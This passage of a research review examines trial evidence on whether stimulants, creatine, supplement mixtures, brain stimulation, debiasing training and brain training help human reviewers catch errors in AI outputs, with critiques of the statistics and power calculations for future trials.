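Alertness helps on reaction tests, but many reviews also require careful thought. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested stimulants on the *knapsack problem*, in which people choose items of different weights and values to get the highest total value within a weight limit. There are many possible combinations, and picking the items with the best ratio of value to weight doesn't always give the best selection.

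Forty people aged 18 to 35 took part in four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in random order. They then attempted eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

People found the best solution on about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change this (p = .11). The average value of their selections was slightly but significantly lower with the drugs. People also worked harder on the drugs, especially on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine.

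| | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time per attempt | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 9 seconds (not significant) |
| Extra moves of an item in or out | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 (not significant) |

According to the University of Cambridge, people took about 50% longer after methylphenidate than after the placebo.

Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs reduced the quality of people's effort, which they measured as the average gain in value per move. This average fell significantly with all three drugs, but part of the fall comes from how it is calculated. If someone reaches the same solution in 18 moves instead of 12, the gain per move drops by a third, even if the extra moves were a sensible search for something better.

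The other evidence is more convincing. When people had taken a drug, the first full selection they tried had less in common with the best solution. This suggests that they were less systematic from the start, rather than just continuing for longer.

In a chess trial by Franke and colleagues, which Repantis and colleagues summarise, players who took methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine also thought longer about their moves and lost significantly more games by running out of time. When the researchers ignored the time limits, the drugs appeared to help. A reviewer who has to process 40 outputs an hour faces a similar constraint, because extra time on one output leaves less for the next.

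In both tasks, participants had to produce a solution, whereas a reviewer judges one that already exists. Extra checks might help a reviewer find an error, even though trying more combinations at random may lead to a poor result in the knapsack task. The trial gives a reason to doubt that more effort always means better work, but it doesn't show that stimulants would make reviewers worse.

### Did the best performers get worse?

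Bowman and colleagues also report that people who gained more value per move than average with the placebo tended to fall below average with a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's results with the placebo and with the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. According to the University of Cambridge's account, however, weaker performers improved only slightly and very occasionally.

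An obvious objection is *regression to the mean*. People who get the highest scores on a test are usually both skilled and lucky. Their luck is unlikely to repeat, so they tend to score closer to average next time. If scores in two sessions have a correlation of 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average in the first will, on average, score only half a standard deviation above it in the second. A drug that did nothing would therefore appear to harm the best performers and help the worst.

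Randomising the order of the sessions does not rule out this explanation, although Bowman and colleagues reject it on that basis. Random order prevents practice from favouring one treatment, but people who scored well with the placebo will still have been luckier than average that day, whether the placebo came first or last.

A better defence is that regression to the mean should bring the top performers closer to average, but not below it. The correlation between the two sets of results should be positive if skill matters at all, or near zero if luck dominates. Correlations of −0.43 and −0.55 need another explanation.

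However, the correlations come from a statistical model, not directly from people's scores. Bowman and colleagues say the model estimates each person's average performance and the drugs' impact on it. If the reported correlations compare placebo performance with that impact (the change from placebo), regression to the mean alone would make them negative. It is also puzzling that people who did relatively well with methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly with dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act in similar ways.

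A second placebo session would help settle the question. Researchers could use the first placebo session to identify the strongest performers, then compare their results on the drug with their results in the second placebo session. Until someone does this, it would be premature to tell an employer that stimulants harm the best reviewers in particular.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

A drug could make reviewers feel sharper than they are. Misplaced confidence in their own judgement already makes people less accurate, as it did in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. An overconfident reviewer might overrule a correct answer or skip a second check on a difficult one.

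Van Cutsem and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Baranski and Pigeau in which sleep-deprived people became overconfident after taking modafinil, particularly in the first few hours. A later study by Baranski and colleagues found only a trend towards mild overconfidence in people who were not sleep-deprived. Other research has been inconsistent, and at least one study found no effect on confidence. There is even less evidence on amphetamine. The 1997 experiment also tested dextroamphetamine, but Van Cutsem and colleagues report overconfidence only for modafinil.

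Van Cutsem and colleagues examined this again in the 11 student pilots, who predicted their performance before each reaction test and rated it afterwards. With the placebo, students tended to give higher ratings when their reactions were faster (correlations of −0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings afterwards). With modafinil, the relationship was not significant. They interpret this as a sign that students overestimated their performance.

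But a weak correlation doesn't show overconfidence. The correlation could be zero for someone who always rates themselves too low, and perfect for someone who always rates themselves 20 points too high. The students marked a line from "poorly" to "extremely well", and no position on that line is correct for a given reaction time. They rated their performance higher with modafinil, but it was also better.

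Van Cutsem and colleagues identify another problem, which is that reaction times varied less with modafinil. Average reaction times stayed between 318 and 338 ms all night and the next day, compared with 326 to 383 ms with the placebo. Students had less variation to notice, so their ratings would have been less closely related to their performance even if their self-awareness was unchanged. The correlations also seem to treat 110 tests from 11 people as independent, which makes them look more certain than they are.

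All 11 students correctly identified which session involved modafinil, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expected the drug to do. After taking modafinil, four said at least once that it would be unsafe for them to fly, compared with seven after the placebo. The students were more alert on modafinil, so they may have been right to feel safer, but the study included no flying task to test this.

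A trial of AI review could measure overconfidence more directly by asking reviewers how likely each verdict is to be correct, then checking whether a drug widens the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

### Side effects and legal status

Healthy volunteers mostly reported minor side effects after a single dose. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, participants reported insomnia, a headache and restlessness after methylphenidate, and two men had trouble falling asleep after modafinil. After caffeine, participants reported restlessness, tiredness and needing to urinate more often. The Dutch trial recorded no adverse events. Five of the 11 student pilots reported problems such as headaches, nausea or palpitations with modafinil, while two had headaches with the placebo. The students also felt sleepier with modafinil on the afternoon after their sleepless night, and such sleepiness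 could affect a reviewer's next shift.

Higher doses may affect judgement. Repantis and colleagues cite research in which 60 mg of methylphenidate and 600 mg of modafinil each made people more likely to mistake other emotions for anger in photographs of faces.

These trials were too small to detect rare harms, and they excluded people with psychiatric conditions. They also tested only one or two doses, so they provide little evidence about daily use. Van Cutsem and colleagues note that regulators have raised concerns about allergic reactions and psychiatric side effects from modafinil.

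Caffeine is legal and widely available, but the other drugs require a prescription. *The impact of neuroscience on society* explains that amphetamine and methylphenidate are Schedule II controlled drugs because of their potential for abuse, and that sports authorities ban both, along with modafinil, as doping substances. An employer therefore can't give these drugs to reviewers as it might coffee.

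Some armed forces make an exception for fatigue. According to Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues, the air forces of Singapore, the United States, India and France have approved modafinil to counter fatigue. A recent review that Van Cutsem and colleagues cite recommends that armed forces allow modafinil only for occasional sleep deprivation and ban it as a general performance enhancer.

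## Do supplements or brain stimulation improve error detection?

Reviewers could try dietary supplements or brain stimulation without a doctor, because supplements don't require a prescription and simple brain stimulators are sold online. But nobody appears to have published a trial in which people took a supplement other than caffeine, or received brain stimulation, and then checked AI outputs or documents of any kind.

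In rested people, creatine has had at most a small effect, and it had none on attention in the largest trial. Mixtures of many ingredients did no better than caffeine alone in two direct comparisons. The results for brain stimulation are more relevant and more impressive, because people who received it learned to spot hidden threats in pictures much better. But the same researchers were involved in all of those brain stimulation experiments.

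### Creatine in rested people

Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP. When a cell uses ATP faster than it can make it, a stored form of creatine helps rebuild it within moments. Strength athletes take creatine for this reason, and it might also help brain cells during demanding mental work. However, the brain makes its own creatine and takes up little from the blood. In one experiment, taking 20 g of creatine a day for four weeks raised brain creatine by 8.7%, but some other studies found no increase.

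In an early trial by Rae and colleagues, taking 5 g of creatine a day for six weeks improved working memory and abstract reasoning by about one standard deviation in 45 young vegetarians. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* (Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) repeated the treatment in a crossover trial with 123 people, about half of them vegetarians. Participants took creatine and a placebo for six weeks each.

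People correctly repeated an average of 8.85 series of digits backwards when taking creatine and 8.44 when taking the placebo (d = 0.17, p = .064). They solved an average of 12.39 reasoning puzzles with creatine and 12.16 with the placebo (d = 0.09, p = .33). Neither difference was significant, and vegetarians did not benefit more than meat-eaters.

Sandkühler and colleagues still think that creatine may have a small benefit. They calculated that their digit results were up to 5.7 times as likely if creatine had a small effect as if it had none. But they got this figure by assuming a benefit of 0.4 series, which is almost exactly what they observed, so no other assumption would have given a higher ratio. When they allowed for a range of possible benefits, the ratio was between 1 and 3.3. The digit result also depended on how they treated extreme scores, with p-values ranging from .009 to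 .37.

Creatine did not help on the tests closest to error detection. One was the d2 test, in which people cross out every *d* with two dashes among similar letters. Scores on it were slightly, but not significantly, better with the placebo (p = .39). Side effects, mostly digestive problems and weight gain, were more common with creatine (17%, against 4% with the placebo).

Other reviews disagree about memory and attention. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults*, combined 16 trials with 492 participants, some of them patients. According to *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, they found improvements in memory (0.31 standard deviations), attention time (0.31) and processing speed (0.51), but no significant effect on overall cognition. The benefits were clearer in people with existing health conditions, and the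 quality of the evidence was low for every outcome except memory.

In *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function*, a European Food Safety Authority panel was more sceptical, finding no consistent effect across the ten human studies from which it could draw conclusions. Some studies reported better working memory after 20 g a day for five to seven days, but studies with lower doses did not. The ten did not include the trial by Rae and colleagues.

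### Creatine after a night without sleep

Creatine might help more when the brain is short of energy. Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues kept 15 people awake on two nights (*Single dose creatine improves cognitive performance*, 2024). At about 8:30 p.m., participants received a placebo or a single large dose of creatine (0.35 g per kilogram of body weight, or about 25 g for a 70 kg person). They took a set of tests before the dose and three more times by early morning.

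The large published benefits, such as people working 29% faster on language tasks, are based on how much people's times changed from the early evening. On the creatine night, people happened to start more slowly, before they had taken anything. The last column of the table compares only the average times after the dose.

| Task | Before the dose (placebo night, creatine night) | After the dose (placebo, creatine) | Published gain in speed | Less time after the dose |
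|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 137 s, 165 s | 161 s, 147 s | 29% | 9% |
| Numbers | 127 s, 147 s | 132 s, 120 s | 24% | 9% |
| Logic | 214 s, 227 s | 216 s, 196 s | 16% | 9% |
| Word memory | 101 s, 112 s | 107 s, 100 s | 18% | 7% |

If the slow start was bad luck, people would probably have sped up later that night even without creatine. A benefit of 7% to 9% is still possible, but that is much less impressive and, with only 15 people, could easily be due to chance. The statistical tests also appear to treat three results from the same person as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

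The same group then tried a lower dose (0.2 g per kilogram) on 29 people. In *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance* (Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues, 2026), they say the results "replicate and confirm" the effects of a single dose. That is generous, because the improvement in word memory did not recur and only the logic score (p = .005) passed their own corrected threshold for significance. People got about 14 of the 17 logic problems right after creatine and 13 after the placebo. The correction allowed for eight combinations of night and testing time, but not for the 19 measures of performance. Correcting for those would have required a p-value below about .003.

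Creatine may also reduce missed signals when oxygen is scarce. *“Heads Up” for Creatine Supplementation and its Potential Applications for Brain Health* describes an experiment in which 15 people breathed air with 10% oxygen for 90 minutes. Those who had taken 20 g of creatine a day for a week missed fewer signals on an attention test. Of the creatine results, this is the closest to error detection, but office air has about twice as much oxygen, so the benefit may not occur there.

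### Mixtures compared with caffeine

Many products sold as "nootropics", or cognitive enhancers, combine plant extracts, amino acids and vitamins. Their makers hope the ingredients will work better together, but each extra ingredient leaves less room in the capsule for an effective dose of the others.

In *Comparable improvements in selective, but not sustained, attention*, Hearris et al. (2026) tested a caffeine-free mixture of ten ingredients at Liverpool John Moores University. The ingredients included ginseng, ginkgo, sage, lion's mane mushroom and the amino acid L-theanine. On three separate days, 26 healthy adults took the mixture, 150 mg of caffeine or a placebo, and did a set of tests one, three and five hours later.

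Caffeine and the mixture each made people respond faster, but not more accurately, on two tests of selective attention, in which they had to ignore distracting arrows or words.

Only caffeine helped on the test of sustained attention. Participants watched digits appear at 100 a minute and had to press a button after three odd or three even digits in a row. They were more accurate with caffeine than with the placebo or the mixture (p < .001 for both), and the mixture did no better than the placebo. Reviewers also have to keep watching for occasional targets, but most would see far fewer than the eight a minute in this test.

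The researchers counted false alarms on this test but did not include them in the results, so it is unclear whether caffeine improved sensitivity or just made people readier to press the button. Participants had also gone without caffeine for 24 hours, so some of the benefit may have come from relieving withdrawal. Caffeine worsened some aspects of mood. It also raised blood pressure, which the mixture did not.

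Adding other ingredients to caffeine can remove its benefits. In an earlier crossover trial, 21 young adults took a placebo, 100 mg of caffeine, or the same amount of caffeine with L-theanine, tyrosine, vinpocetine and two B vitamins. Ninety minutes later, they remembered 2.4 fewer words from a list of 15 after the mixture than after caffeine alone. They also moved more slowly on two reaction tests. Half an hour after taking the mixture, people said they felt more alert than with the placebo but did not perform better, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude from feeling alert that the mixture had helped.

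Simpler combinations may work better. Hearris and colleagues cite research in which L-theanine strengthened caffeine's effects on performance and mood, and other work in which it reduced the rise in blood pressure from caffeine. A meta-analysis, *Caffeine and taurine*, estimates that the combination improves cognitive performance by 0.53 standard deviations. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.03 to 1.07, so the true benefit could be negligible. It is also uncertain whether the combination works better than caffeine alone.

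Cognitive enhancement supplements may not contain what their labels list. Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2021), in *Five Unapproved Drugs Found in Cognitive Enhancement Supplements*, tested ten products and found that nine of the 12 drug quantities stated on the labels were wrong. They chose products likely to contain unapproved drugs, so the result may not apply to supplements in general.

### How trials make supplements look better

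The Liverpool trial illustrates the problem of measuring many outcomes. The researchers report 14 measures of mental performance, and the mixture beat the placebo on two. If the mixture had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of a significant difference on at least one would still be about 51%. A strict correction for 14 measures would require a p-value below .0036. Caffeine's effect on sustained attention would meet that threshold, but neither of the mixture's benefits would.

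The researchers did not make such a correction. They argue that it isn't necessary when a trial compares distinct treatments, but this argument doesn't address the number of outcomes. They also registered the trial only after it took place, so readers can't check which outcomes they originally considered most important.

Science in Sport, a sports nutrition company, funded the trial, and one of the researchers is a consultant for it. The paper doesn't say who makes the mixture. Company funding doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers report that the mixture failed to improve sustained attention. But the funding is another reason to want the outcomes fixed in advance, because a company benefits if researchers emphasise the two successes out of 14.

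Sponsored trials can also have negative results. *Acute Treatment with the Nootropic CILTEP® Does Not Improve Cognitive Performance* (Possemis, Caldenhove and colleagues, 2024) received part of its funding from Natural Stacks, which sells the product.

Small samples exaggerate benefits in another way. In a crossover trial with 15 people, the average measured benefit must be at least 0.55 standard deviations (of the differences between each person's two results) to be significant. If the true benefit is 0.2, any significant result showing a benefit will be at least 2.7 times too large. Journals and news reports tend to favour significant results, so the first trials people hear about are often the ones whose results chance inflated most. This may be why Rae and colleagues found a much larger effect than the trial with 123 people did.

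Researchers may find a difference in the brain even when a supplement doesn't improve performance. In *Effect of a Plant-Based Nootropic Supplement on Perceptual Decision-Making* (2024), 37 people took either Mind Lab Pro or a placebo for 60 days, then judged whether blurred pictures, each shown for a twentieth of a second, contained a face or a car. The supplement didn't improve their speed or accuracy.

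The researchers nonetheless conclude that the supplement benefits brain health, because brain recordings from the two groups differed. But they used an algorithm to search for the sets of electrodes that differed most between the groups, and then tested whether those sets differed. Such a search will find some large differences even if the supplement does nothing. The researchers corrected for the number of final tests, but not for the search.

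### Learning to spot hidden threats

*Transcranial direct current stimulation* (tDCS) sends a weak current, usually 1 or 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire by itself, but it may make them slightly more or less likely to fire in response to other signals. Researchers compare tDCS with a sham treatment, in which the current is very low or stops after a few seconds, so that people feel some tingling and can't easily tell which treatment they are getting.

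*TDCS guided using fMRI significantly accelerates learning to identify concealed objects* (Clark, Coffman and colleagues, 2012) tested transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) on 96 people who were learning to find threats, such as hidden bombs, in scenes from a virtual world. Participants had to work out from feedback what a threat looked like. Those who received 2 milliamps for 30 minutes during training learned significantly more than those who received 0.1 milliamps, and an hour later they had improved about twice as much.

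In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Augments Perceptual Sensitivity and 24-Hour Retention in a Complex Threat Detection Task*, Falcone, Coffman and colleagues (2012) tested 37 people to see whether stimulation raised the hit rate by improving detection or just by making people more suspicious. By the end of training, the stimulated group's d′, a measure of how well people distinguish threats from non-threats, was more than double that of the sham group, with no change in their readiness to report a threat. The advantage was still there the next day.

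Another experiment, *Impact of tDCS on performance and learning of target detection* (Coffman, Trumbo and colleagues, 2012), found a d′ of 1.77 with the stronger current and 0.95 with the weaker one. With a neutral criterion, people would catch 81% of threats with the stronger current and 68% with the weaker one, with false alarm rates of 19% and 32%. The benefit also appeared when the experimenters didn't know who was receiving which current, so their expectations probably don't explain it.

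These are the enhancement experiments closest to inspection work. Participants judged whether something was wrong with a scene, and some scenes were harmless, which let the researchers measure false alarms as well as hits. Most supplement trials measured reaction times or memory instead.

But the experiments show only that the current sped up learning, not that it would help someone who already knows what errors look like. If the result applies to AI review at all, it suggests stimulating people while they practice on known errors rather than during their daily work. It may not apply, because finding a hidden bomb means recognizing a visual pattern, while finding an error in a contract summary may require knowing the law.

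Clark and Coffman were involved in all three experiments, so they can't show whether an independent laboratory would get the same results. Participants may also have noticed the stronger current, because 2 milliamps usually tingles more than 0.1.

### Stimulation during long watches

Stimulation might also help reviewers whose attention fades. *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 19 people doing a simulated air traffic control task. With sham stimulation, people detected fewer targets over time. They detected more with real stimulation, but the effect depended on timing and electrode placement. Some participants received it early in the task and others late, so each comparison involved very few people.

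Later research has been less encouraging. Jacoby and Lavidor (2018) report no benefit in *Null tDCS Effects in a Sustained Attention Task*. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) combined earlier experiments on healthy adults in *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations From Single-session Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*. They found no significant effect in any of their 59 analyses.

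Critics objected that the review combined experiments with different electrode positions and timings, which could hide an effect that occurs only under certain conditions. The review also left out outcomes that only one research group had studied, which probably excluded the threat-detection experiments. The review therefore gives reason to doubt that stimulation improves thinking in general, but it doesn't directly test whether stimulation helps people learn to find hidden threats.

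## Do gains on other tasks carry over to reviewing AI outputs?

Brain stimulation helped people learn to find hidden bombs in pictures, and caffeine helped people find wrong verbs in a news story. Neither result shows that a reviewer would catch more errors in an AI-written contract summary. The gain would have to carry over to a different task, then to a different kind of error, and eventually to a different AI model.

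Outside AI review, training has often improved performance on tasks similar to the ones people practised. There is little evidence that it helps with less similar tasks. One computer game may have improved business students' choices in an unrelated exercise weeks later, or it may only have made them more cautious.

### From an attention test to a stronger model's errors

Suppose a pill improves people's scores on an attention test. An employer who gives it to reviewers is making four assumptions:

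- People who do better on an attention test also read more carefully.
- People who read more carefully are better at judging AI answers.
- People who catch seeded errors also catch natural ones, meaning mistakes that a model makes by itself.
- People who catch one model's errors also catch those of a stronger model.

If each step preserved half of the gain, a sixteenth would remain. Training on real AI answers avoids most of these steps, but reviewers still have to apply what they learned to new material. The French pupils did this with unfamiliar science problems two days after their workshop.

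Research on caffeine partly tests whether gains in attention carry over to reading, because researchers have measured its effects on both. Caffeine speeds up reactions on attention tests, but it helped proofreaders with only one of four types of mistake. The two kinds of trial used different people, so it's unknown whether those whose attention improved most also became the best proofreaders.

Careful reading doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Reviewers often succeed because of what they already know, and reading more closely doesn't give them that knowledge. In the emissions experiment, people caught most of the mixed-up digits but missed most of the violations of accounting rules.

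Planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes on its own. A researcher who plants an error usually changes one detail in a sound answer, so that detail may clash with the rest of the answer. But a model that misreads which year a question is about can produce a table, a total and a conclusion that are all wrong yet consistent with one another. The physicians in Pakistan faced planted errors, while the Estonian students judged ChatGPT's own mistakes, but their tasks were too different for us to tell from their results which kind of error is harder to find.

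A stronger model will probably stop making the easy errors first. If half of a model's errors were confused digits and half broke accounting rules, reviewers would catch about 57% of them at the rates in the emissions experiment (82% for digits and 31% for rules). If the next model no longer confused digits, the same reviewers would catch 31% of its errors, and any practice at spotting confused digits would no longer help. Practice in the spacecraft simulation also seemed to help only with the kind of failure that students had already encountered.

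### Training people out of biased thinking

*Debiasing training* teaches people to notice and correct common errors in their own reasoning. It often targets confirmation bias, which may have made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Researchers have also tested for transfer to other tasks more thoroughly in debiasing training than in most areas.

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared two kinds of training in two experiments, each covering three biases. They randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and how to avoid them, but only the game gave players practice and personal feedback. In one experiment, 243 people completed the training, and in the other, 238 did.

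| Fall in overall bias score | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, immediately | 46% | 19% |
| Experiment 1, after 8 weeks | 35% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, immediately | 32% | 26% |
| Experiment 2, after 12 weeks | 24% | 19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, and everyone took a version of the test three times, so some of the fall may come from familiarity with the test. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, although by 12 weeks the difference was no longer quite significant (p = .057).

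Right after training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising and naming the biases (69 versus 59 points out of 100 in the first experiment), but their own answers were more biased. An employer who compared the two programmes with a knowledge quiz would have picked the one that was worse at reducing bias.

The game covered three forms of confirmation bias, but players also did better on three others in the test, and still did eight weeks later (d = 0.65). However, they were answering the same sort of questionnaire as before, so this is near transfer.

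### A business case outside the course

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) looked for far transfer in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the game that targets confirmation bias to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Only some of them had played the game by then.

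In the case, modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, each student decides whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The payoffs favour racing. A graph of the temperatures at which engines failed seems inconclusive. Only a student who compares it with a second graph, of races without failures, can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

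Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students (p = .022). This is a relative reduction of 19%, the figure given in the published abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The accepted manuscript gives 29%, which doesn't match these percentages.

Students picked their own training dates instead of being randomly assigned, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier ones. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the training could have caused that. The difference remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this test, grades and other characteristics. It was even larger (50% against 86%) among students who played within a day of the case, who should have been more alike. However, the published statistics imply that this comparison included only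 14 untrained students.

For error detection, a bigger problem is that withdrawing was always the right answer. Training that only made students more cautious would have looked like a success, just as a more suspicious reviewer gets a higher hit rate. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for students' confidence in their choice, but a cautious student can be entirely confident about withdrawing.

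The students' written reasons don't settle whether training made them better at finding the flaw. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it, and they made no more use of temperature, the decisive evidence. If they had got better at finding the flaw, they would probably have mentioned it more often. However, the measure of temperature use is crude because it also counted students who misread the data. A fair test would add a second case in which racing was the right choice.

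### Reviews and later trials

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that measured debiasing at least two weeks after training, or in realistic conditions different from the training. Only 12 of the 52 studies they screened qualified. All 12 measured retention, and most of those that used games found that the benefit lasted. Only one also tested transfer to a different setting, and it appears from its description to be the racing study. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that debiasing substantially improves real decisions.

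More trials have appeared since, but they mostly leave this question open. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. This effect is much smaller than those of the detective game. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and Swaryandini and colleagues are uncertain whether the learning carries over beyond the classroom.

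Experienced professionals may benefit too. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a short lecture and a group exercise to people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in 56 analysts and 116 students, on questions about national risks and on general ones. But the study again had no untrained group, and the second test came the same day. The group exercise was the racing case that the earlier study had used to test transfer.

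Training against social bias has a similar record. CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement* draws on 38 studies from workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools, and finds that such training may raise awareness but doesn't consistently make decisions fairer.

### Brain training

In brain training, people practise a general ability, such as holding items in memory, in the hope of improving at any task that uses it. If this worked, an employer could train reviewers' attention or memory instead of having them practise on AI outputs.

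Gains seem to carry over only to tasks similar to the one practised. *Towards Augmenting Humans in the Field* (Marois and Lafond, 2022) describes an experiment by Maraver and colleagues in which people practised either a memory task or a task that required them to hold back responses. Only the group that practised holding back responses improved on reasoning puzzles, and neither group improved on a test of mental flexibility.

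Reviews differ on whether far transfer occurs. Marois and Lafond cite several meta-analyses that found small benefits, including one by Au and colleagues (2015) in which memory training slightly raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence. But Sala and colleagues (2019) found that far transfer fell to zero once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results. Placebo effects matter because someone who has spent weeks on a brain-training programme may expect to do better and try harder.

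The benefits reported in even the favourable reviews of brain training are on other laboratory tests. Reviewing a contract summary has less in common with a memory exercise than a reasoning puzzle does, so brain training is unlikely to make people better at reviewing AI outputs.

### Does checking with AI weaken the skill?

People who check facts with an AI's help might get better at checking them alone, or might come to depend on the AI. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 online participants in the United States and Britain for four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone. Half of the items were fake.

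Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < .001). The week 0 score comes from the test at the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes this as a drop from before the study started.

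The test at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill, because people came to it fresh. Accuracy on this test fell by 6.8 points, but the drop was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). The difference between the two declines could also be due to chance (p ≈ .17, calculated from the published errors, assuming they are independent).

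Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot caused either decline. The later items may have been harder, or people may have been tired of the task by their third session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would have helped. The lung-scan experiment had such a group, and students who had worked with an AI did better alone afterwards than students who had not.

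Accuracy on fake news fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. People caught fewer fakes but didn't raise fewer false alarms, so they had become worse at telling fake from real, not just more trusting. The study doesn't show whether their ability to catch an AI's mistakes changed, because the researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong.

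Danry told MIT News that an AI that gives direct answers is more likely to foster reliance, while one that asks questions helps people learn. The study did not compare two such chatbots, because everyone used the same one. A language model later sorted the conversations by the strategies they contained. People whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be better at detecting fakes unaided afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = .047). The correlation with accuracy before the conversation was stronger, at 0.46, so the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

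The researchers also tested up to 21 strategies against three measures of accuracy, so chance alone would produce a few results like these. Some questions were associated with worse performance. People tended to detect fewer fakes after the chatbot asked how confident they were (−0.42). A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks or one that tells. It should also count false alarms, because in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who had to work out the AI's answer for themselves rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

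### When errors are rarer than in the laboratory

Half of the answers in the Estonian trial were wrong, as were four of the seven scored claims in the emissions experiment. In the physician trials, half of the cases had flawed advice. Experimenters include many errors because they need them to measure how often people catch them. But AI systems used at work may err far less often.

The gap can widen quickly as models improve. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o was wrong on about 27% of the statements. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access may have been wrong on only about 5%, because many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key.

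Reviewers who rarely see errors need more evidence before they flag one. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes is:

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

The table applies this to an invented remedy that raises a reviewer's d′ from 1.5 to 2.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught before | Errors caught after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
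| 50% | 77% | 84% | 7 |
| 10% | 24% | 46% | 22 |
| 2% | 3% | 17% | 14 |

A hit rate measured in a laboratory could therefore greatly overestimate the share of errors reviewers will catch at work. But a gain in sensitivity may help more at work than in the laboratory, because reviewers who can more easily tell correct outputs from incorrect ones can be less reluctant to flag errors.

Remedies that only make people more suspicious look worse when errors are rare. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, raising reviewers' hit rate from 60% to 70% and their false alarm rate from 20% to 30% means they catch two more errors but make 98 more needless checks.

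The formula probably exaggerates how much people adjust. If someone uses a neutral criterion and misses 7% of targets when half of the pictures contain one, the formula predicts that they will miss 53% when only 1% of pictures do. In the experiment by Wolfe's group, misses rose from 7% to 30%. A trial would have to measure how far reviewers of AI outputs adjust.

### How many reviewers a trial needs

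Even a useful improvement is hard to detect in a small trial. Suppose a course raises the hit rate from 50% to 60%, and researchers want an 80% chance of finding this at the usual 5% significance level. If each person reviews one wrong output, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

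Giving each person more errors to find reduces this number, but not in proportion, because careful people tend to catch more of the errors they are given than careless people do. The *intraclass correlation* measures how similar each person's results are across errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. With m errors each, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation, then divide by m. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 385 × 2.8 ÷ 10, or about 108 people. At that correlation, adding more errors could not reduce the group size below 77.

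The next table uses the same method and assumed correlation to estimate what some of the earlier trials could have detected if they had compared hit rates and the comparison group's hit rate had been 50%.

| Trial | People per group | Wrong outputs each | Smallest rise it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian lesson | about 18 | 4 | 50% to 77% |
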